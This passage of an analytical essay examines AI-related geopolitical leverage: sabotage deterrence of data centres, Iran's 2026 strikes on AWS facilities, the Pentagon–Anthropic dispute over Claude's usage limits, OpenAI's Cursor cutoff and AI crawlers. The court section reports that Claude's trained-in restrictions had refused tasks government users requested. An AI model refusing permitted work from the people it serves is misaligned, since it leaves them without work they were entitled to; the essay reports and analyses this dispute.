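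Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest keeping data centres away from cities and relying on covert cyberattacks, which are less likely to start a war. But covert attacks also deter less, because a company that blames its failed training run on a software fault has no reason to abandon the project. Mueller adds that an attacker who expects to stay unidentified is hard to deter with threats of retaliation.

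The comparison with nuclear weapons is also flawed. In the Cold War, both sides' cities were vulnerable, but each side hid some missiles in submarines and could retaliate after an attack, so neither had to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. Under MAIM, the AI project itself is vulnerable, so its owner has a reason to finish quickly and its rival has a reason to strike before then.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer their critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that if states are going to threaten sabotage anyway, measures to make the threats safer are worth having, even if the resulting deterrence is imperfect. The argument depends on their forecast of how states would behave.

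The record of attacks on nuclear programmes gives that forecast only limited support. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, but none of those three countries had nuclear weapons. The cases show that states sometimes sabotage a technology they fear, but they are poor evidence that the United States or China would take the same risk against the other. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of the hype about AI's effects on deterrence.

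### How likely is a preventive attack?

Most research on this question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compare three scenarios in which the race to build AGI might lead to war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in a later version of their study:

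- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, including how fast it will be and how long it will last
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

These variables correspond closely to the condition for a preventive attack in the fishing dispute.

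Burdette and Demelash conclude that a war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one. The second conclusion seems plausible, because a state that already has AGI knows what it would lose if others caught up, and may also have better weapons to stop them. A state that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast that the opponent will get a monopoly. Both conclusions come from analysing scenarios, since nobody has yet had a monopoly on AGI.

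However, *The Manhattan Trap* reports that in one war game simulating a race to superintelligence, players in second place regularly went to war with the leader. The players presumably accepted that superintelligence was possible and near, because the game was about a race to build it. Real leaders might not believe this, and the risk of attack depends heavily on whether they do.

The RAND study that Clark quotes finds the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think these will arrive quickly and last. If leaders expect AI to spread slowly, they have reason to think a country that is behind will have time to catch up. Mueller thinks leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how fast it is really approaching. A government could therefore start a war to prevent a rival from gaining an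 advantage, even if the rival would never have gained it.

Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a problem this creates. People who think AI will soon be very powerful want governments to understand this, but convincing leaders could make them more willing to attack. Clark recognises that most people would find it crazy to keep this from leaders instead.

Chinese leaders may not believe they are in a race that they must stop. Mueller suggests they might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. An attack could destroy the research they hoped to steal. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They still worry about miscalculation, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and two governments may therefore disagree about which is stronger.

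Experts also disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack. The study that Clark quotes recommends several well-protected data centres, so that no single strike could stop AGI development. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify theirs, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Leaving data centres exposed could help keep the peace if the danger of sabotage would persuade a state to abandon its bid for dominance, but it makes an attack more tempting if the state would go ahead regardless.

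### What it costs to come second

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as a game between two countries. Each can develop AGI at an ordinary pace or hurry by neglecting safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B.

Suppose A is 100 and B is 40. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that hurries alone has an 80 percent chance. AGI from a hurried project does both countries an expected harm of H. If neither hurries, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70.

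If H is 20, a country that hurries alone can expect

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 20 = 72

This is more than 70, so it hurries. Its rival then does better by hurrying too, and each ends up with 50. If H is 40, hurrying alone is worth only 56, so neither country hurries if it trusts the other to go slowly. But if it expects the other to hurry, it still does better by hurrying. This fits the RAND model's main result that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks outweigh the advantage of coming first, although countries may still race.

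The countries in this game can't attack each other, so the game doesn't directly show how likely war is. But the gap between A and B affects the temptation to attack as well as the decision to hurry. With B at 40, a country whose rival is going slowly will hurry as long as H is below 22.5. If coming second would mean losing everything, so that B is zero, it will hurry as long as H is below 37.5, and it will also have more reason to sabotage the leader. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a related set of games to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

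Fearon argues in his chapter of the 2025 collection that a nuclear-armed country would not lose everything by coming second. It could still destroy the leader's cities without first defeating the leader's army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet the US government has not been able to make it give up its nuclear programme.

To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, a country with AGI would need to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers both very unlikely. A disarming attack would require thousands of steps to work the first time, with no realistic way to test them beforehand. The rival could also add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or find ways to deliver bombs without missiles. He concludes that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over a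 nuclear-armed state.

The fishing dispute illustrates why nuclear weapons matter so much. Making war slightly more damaging did little to prevent an attack. Fighting was worth 6 to the city minus the damage it would suffer, while waiting was worth at least 1, which the controller could offer that year. If the damage exceeds 5, the city never attacks, however weak its navy will be next year. The damage from a nuclear war would far exceed almost anything a government could gain from it.

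Fearon's argument is less reassuring for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. He thinks AI that improved the aiming of ordinary missiles could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. The argument is also less reassuring in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a disarming attack could make governments quick to strike, and Fearon accepts that mutual fear is the more likely route to a nuclear first strike. These arguments concern a technology that does not yet exist, though they draw on long experience with nuclear weapons.

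The leader might also reassure its rivals that coming second would be safe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could promise this publicly, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules governing its AI systems' behavior. It could also look for measures that would make an attack on those countries very difficult or even impossible.

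This is a commitment problem, because the penalty for breaking a promise might seem trivial beside what a much stronger United States could gain, and a future president might have different aims. Patell and Guest admit that it would be difficult to reassure other countries credibly if they were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power. If they were unsure, a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack. The promise might also need to last only until those countries caught up.

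A country that doubts such promises can prepare to live with a stronger rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops AGI first.

### Data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran attacked data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to companies and governments. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that Iran struck two of them in the United Arab Emirates in the first days of the war. Millennium Post's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centres?* dates both strikes to before dawn on 1 March, while w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* dates the second to 2 March. Millennium Post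 also describes the strikes as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime.

Amazon blamed drones for the damage on 2 March and said that its Emirati operation could not reliably support customers' applications. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the attacks disrupted banking, payments, ride-sharing and food delivery. An AWS data centre in Bahrain was also damaged at the start of March, but Millennium Post reports that it is less clear that Iran meant to hit it.

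On 31 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Nvidia, as "legitimate targets". Simanjuntak, a fellow at the Asia Society, writes that the Guard accused them of supporting American intelligence operations, communications technology and AI. The next day Iran struck an AWS data centre in Bahrain, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026).

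The Revolutionary Guard also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the evidence for this is much weaker. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) attributes the claim to the Guard itself, and the news aggregator NBot, in *What data centers did Iran target?* (2026), lists it as denied. American or Israeli forces also reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran in March, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

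Iran targeted computing facilities, saying it was retaliating for the killing of Iranians and attacking data centres that supported its enemies' military and intelligence operations. It apparently wasn't trying to regain a supply of chips or stop a rival from building AGI. Its complaint against the 18 companies was partly about AI, but it did not claim that their computing power would give the United States a lasting advantage.

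The strikes are evidence that drones can put commercial data centres out of action, which supports the claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors that data centres are hard to protect. But the buildings hit were close to Iran, in countries without nuclear weapons, and a war had already begun. The attacks therefore don't show that a state could strike data centres inside the United States or China without starting a much larger war.

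The attacks suggest that an enemy could want to destroy a data centre even if it doesn't fear superintelligence. The American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, although it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its work. If armed forces come to rely on AI for more of their planning and intelligence, the data centres that run it will be worth attacking even in wars that have nothing to do with an AI race.

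## What happens when a company controls access to AI models, cloud services or data?

A company that supplies AI models, cloud services or data can cut off its customers, much as a state can close a strait. Courts, newspapers and software developers depend on the companies that run data centres, and so do Iran's enemies. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres because, it said, they served those enemies.

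But a contract usually sets how much notice the customer gets, and a court can enforce it. Nobody could enforce the controller's promise to cap the port city's toll. Customers can also switch faster. A developer can often move to a rival AI model in weeks, while Europe needed two years to replace most of its Russian gas.

Suppose a business gets 100 units of value a year from one AI model and would get 90 from a rival model. If switching takes two months and the business is cut off without warning, it loses 25 units in the first year, because it has no model for two months. With two months' notice, it loses only 10.

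A government that depends on a company can also use the law against its supplier. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president order companies to put national defence work ahead of work for other customers.

### The Defense Department and Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The judge set out this history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

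That autumn the Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack targets by itself. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the lawmakers who wrote existing laws did not foresee the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

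Anthropic never cut the Department off. Its limits on military use existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Department used Claude. The D.C. Circuit judges who later heard the dispute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) were more worried about restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. They noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The Department therefore feared that Claude might refuse a task at a bad moment, even if Anthropic never meant to withdraw it.

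On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop his department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

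Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Department then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

Hegseth had said that the Department had many other suppliers, so it could have ended the contract. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. Suppose the Department's own business was worth 2 to Anthropic, its contractors' business was worth 30, and Anthropic would have lost 10 in reputation and principle by dropping the two limits. The threat of losing 2 wouldn't have persuaded Anthropic to give in, but the threat of losing 32 should have. If Anthropic thought there was an 80 percent chance that a court would quickly strike down the ban, however, its expected loss from refusing was 2 +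 0.2 × 30 = 8, which is less than 10, so refusing made sense again.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban on contractors. She also noted that the Department had kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here". Those talks are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

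In the Washington case, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Department's decision on 25 September by two votes to one. It had earlier refused to pause the decision while it heard the case, reasoning that the financial harm to one company mattered less than interference in how the military obtained AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

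The difference lies partly in the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" how a product works. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought the law depended on what the company did.

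On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to do so because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

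So far neither side has got what it wanted. Anthropic has kept its two limits but lost the Department's business, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Department. The Department has dropped a supplier whose terms it disliked, but it hasn't obtained Claude without the limits. Other agencies may still use Claude under the Washington ruling, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

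Removing Claude also seems to have taken longer than planned. Huamani described it as ongoing in late September, more than six months after the decision, though the lawsuits may have caused some of the delay.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with the help of AI models from several companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then.

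OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would obey its terms. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, it broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, violated OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owns both companies. xAI had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. Access to an AI model differs from access to oil in this respect, because a company can use the model's answers to build a substitute.

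OpenAI's contract let it cancel only for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost that right. The controller of the strait had the same reason to act early when the city's new road was about to open. OpenAI gave notice early but delayed the cancellation for as long as the contract allowed, so developers had 76 days to prepare.

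Cursor's dependence on OpenAI was probably modest. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for only 5 percent of its AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*). The figure is unconfirmed, and Truell had a reason to make the loss sound small. Developers could also have bought access to OpenAI's models directly from OpenAI and used it inside Cursor (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). They would have paid OpenAI's standard prices.

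On 12 November OpenAI extended the deadline instead of ending access. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build". The tool now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including the flagship, Astra. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on how customers could use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)).

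The threat may have worked, since OpenAI had wanted assurance about how SpaceX would use its models and says it got some. But OpenAI also dropped a cut-off it had publicly justified by its distrust of Musk. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may not have wanted to lose a popular sales channel before going public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing power to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If OpenAI rented from SpaceX, each would hold something the other needed, but nothing confirms that a rental was part of the deal.

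### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

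Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC as an organisation, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection". In both versions Khan lost his Microsoft account, but it is less clear whether Microsoft or the court took the final step.

The court could not compel Microsoft to ignore American law, so it looked for other software. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company. Khan could change his email provider by himself, but for the court, switching software meant retraining staff and transferring files.

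Some European governments were also moving away from American software, though not always because of Khan. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft in October 2025, after about six months' work, but it had decided to leave well before the sanctions. Denmark's digital ministry announced its own move in June 2025, a few weeks after the Associated Press report, when Denmark was also worried about Trump's designs on Greenland. In January 2026 France said its civil service would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with a French video service by 2027.

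In April 2025, Microsoft had tried to reassure its European customers by promising to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that partners could keep the services running. These promises make a general cut-off less likely, but they don't help a person whom Washington has lawfully sanctioned or remove the risk of surveillance. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate he couldn't guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data.

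The European Union's Data Act has made it easier for customers to leave any cloud company. They have to give at most two months' notice, and from January 2027 suppliers may not charge them for switching.

### Why press a company instead of a government?

Washington could reach Khan through a company that had to obey American law, so it didn't need to persuade the Dutch government, which hosts the court, to cut him off. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) considers a powerful state's related choice between threatening foreign companies and threatening the government of the country where they operate. To keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, for example, the United States could press ASML or the Dutch government.

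In one model, a powerful state supplies something that all of a country's firms use. Some of those firms also use a rival state's technology, such as Huawei's network equipment, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. The powerful state wants these firms to give up the rival's technology.

Suppose 100 firms each earn 10 from the rival technology if they all use it fully, but only 4 if the others abandon it. Each also earns 5 from the powerful state's product. The state threatens the firms one by one, saying it will cut off its product unless they abandon the rival technology. A firm that expects the others to give in would earn 4 by refusing and 5 by complying, so it complies. Together the firms give up 1,000 to keep 500. Their government would consider the combined loss, so it would rather refuse on behalf of them all.

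This depends on each firm expecting the others to comply. If a firm expected the others all to refuse, it would earn 10 by refusing too, and the threat would fail.

Threatening the government works better than threatening the firms with the rival technology when those firms hardly need the powerful state's product. If the product were worth only 2 to each firm, they wouldn't abandon the rival technology to keep it. But if the country's other industries would lose 900 without the product, the government would lose 1,100 by refusing and 1,000 by complying, so it would order the firms to abandon the technology.

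Clayton and his co-authors assume that the target's government takes no precautions while the state threatens its firms, an assumption that fits Europe poorly after the Khan affair. They also study foreign firms, whereas a state can regulate its own companies directly. Yet something similar can happen among a state's own companies. Each AI company that accepts "all lawful uses" makes a competitor that refuses easier to replace, and has little reason to consider that effect. Similarly, a company that obeys the sanctions on Khan loses one customer, but the damage to Europeans' trust hurts the whole American cloud industry.

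### Websites and AI crawlers

AI companies depend on other people's text to train their models and to answer questions about recent events. They collect much of it with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. A site owner can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that sites had fully restricted about 5 percent of a widely used collection of web text, mostly within the previous year. Among the collection's most important and best-maintained sources, the share was at least 28 percent.

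A single site has little leverage because an AI company can usually do without it, but site owners have more when they act together. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It also started testing a system that lets sites charge for each page crawled. Cloudflare can combine the power of many small sites, much as a government can combine the power of its firms in Clayton and colleagues' model. It can also block crawlers rather than just ask their operators to stay away.

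Some AI companies paid for access to data. Google agreed to license content from the discussion site Reddit, reportedly for about $60 million a year. Amazon licensed articles from *The New York Times* while the newspaper was suing OpenAI and Microsoft, in a case filed in December 2023, for using its work without a licence.

Other companies allegedly got around the blocks. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary web browser when sites blocked it. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. That October, Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that collect web data. Reddit said it had planted a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity's service was showing the post's contents within hours. If that is right, blocking Perplexity's crawler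 led the company to get Reddit's content through Google instead.

How much a publisher can charge an AI company for a licence depends on what the company may lawfully do without one. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train its models on printed books that it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Under that ruling, an AI company can buy one copy of a book instead of a licence. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. In the same week as the ruling, another judge in the same court wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, because the models could flood the market with competing works. If other judges follow him, authors and publishers will have much more leverage.

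Site owners also depend on some of the companies they want to charge. Google used the same crawler for ordinary search and for the AI summaries above its results, so a site couldn't block it without disappearing from search. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content on unfair terms.

### Did the easiest switchers simply switch?

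Ease of switching does not fully explain these responses. If it did, parties with good alternatives would leave quietly, while those without would give in or fight.

| Dependent party | Alternative to the supplier | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Other AI companies, within about six months | Blacklisted the supplier |
| Cursor | Rival models, or OpenAI access that developers bought themselves | Stayed and reached a new agreement |
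| Khan | Another email service | Switched |
| International Criminal Court | Other office software, after a longer move | Began to switch |
| AI companies | Other text, or books they bought | Paid, fought in court or allegedly evaded the block |

Khan fits the prediction best. Cursor doesn't fit it, because it had several alternatives and still kept OpenAI's models. Its notice period gave both companies time to reconsider before anyone lost access, and both could profit from continuing.

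The Defense Department is the clearest exception. It was free to use other suppliers, but it also punished Anthropic, the one it was leaving. Judge Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, while the Department said it was protecting itself from a product it couldn't trust. Either way, it could do this because it had state power. The ICC faced a more serious restriction on its prosecutor but had no such power over Microsoft, so it switched to other software.

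Legal power thus explains the harshest response better than ease of switching does, though easy switching made that response less harmful to the department. With no substitute for Claude, the department would have hurt itself badly by banning it and might have used the Defense Production Act instead. The disputes in the table are also famous ones. A business that changes its AI supplier over a price rise seldom makes the news, so quiet switching is probably far more common than the table suggests.
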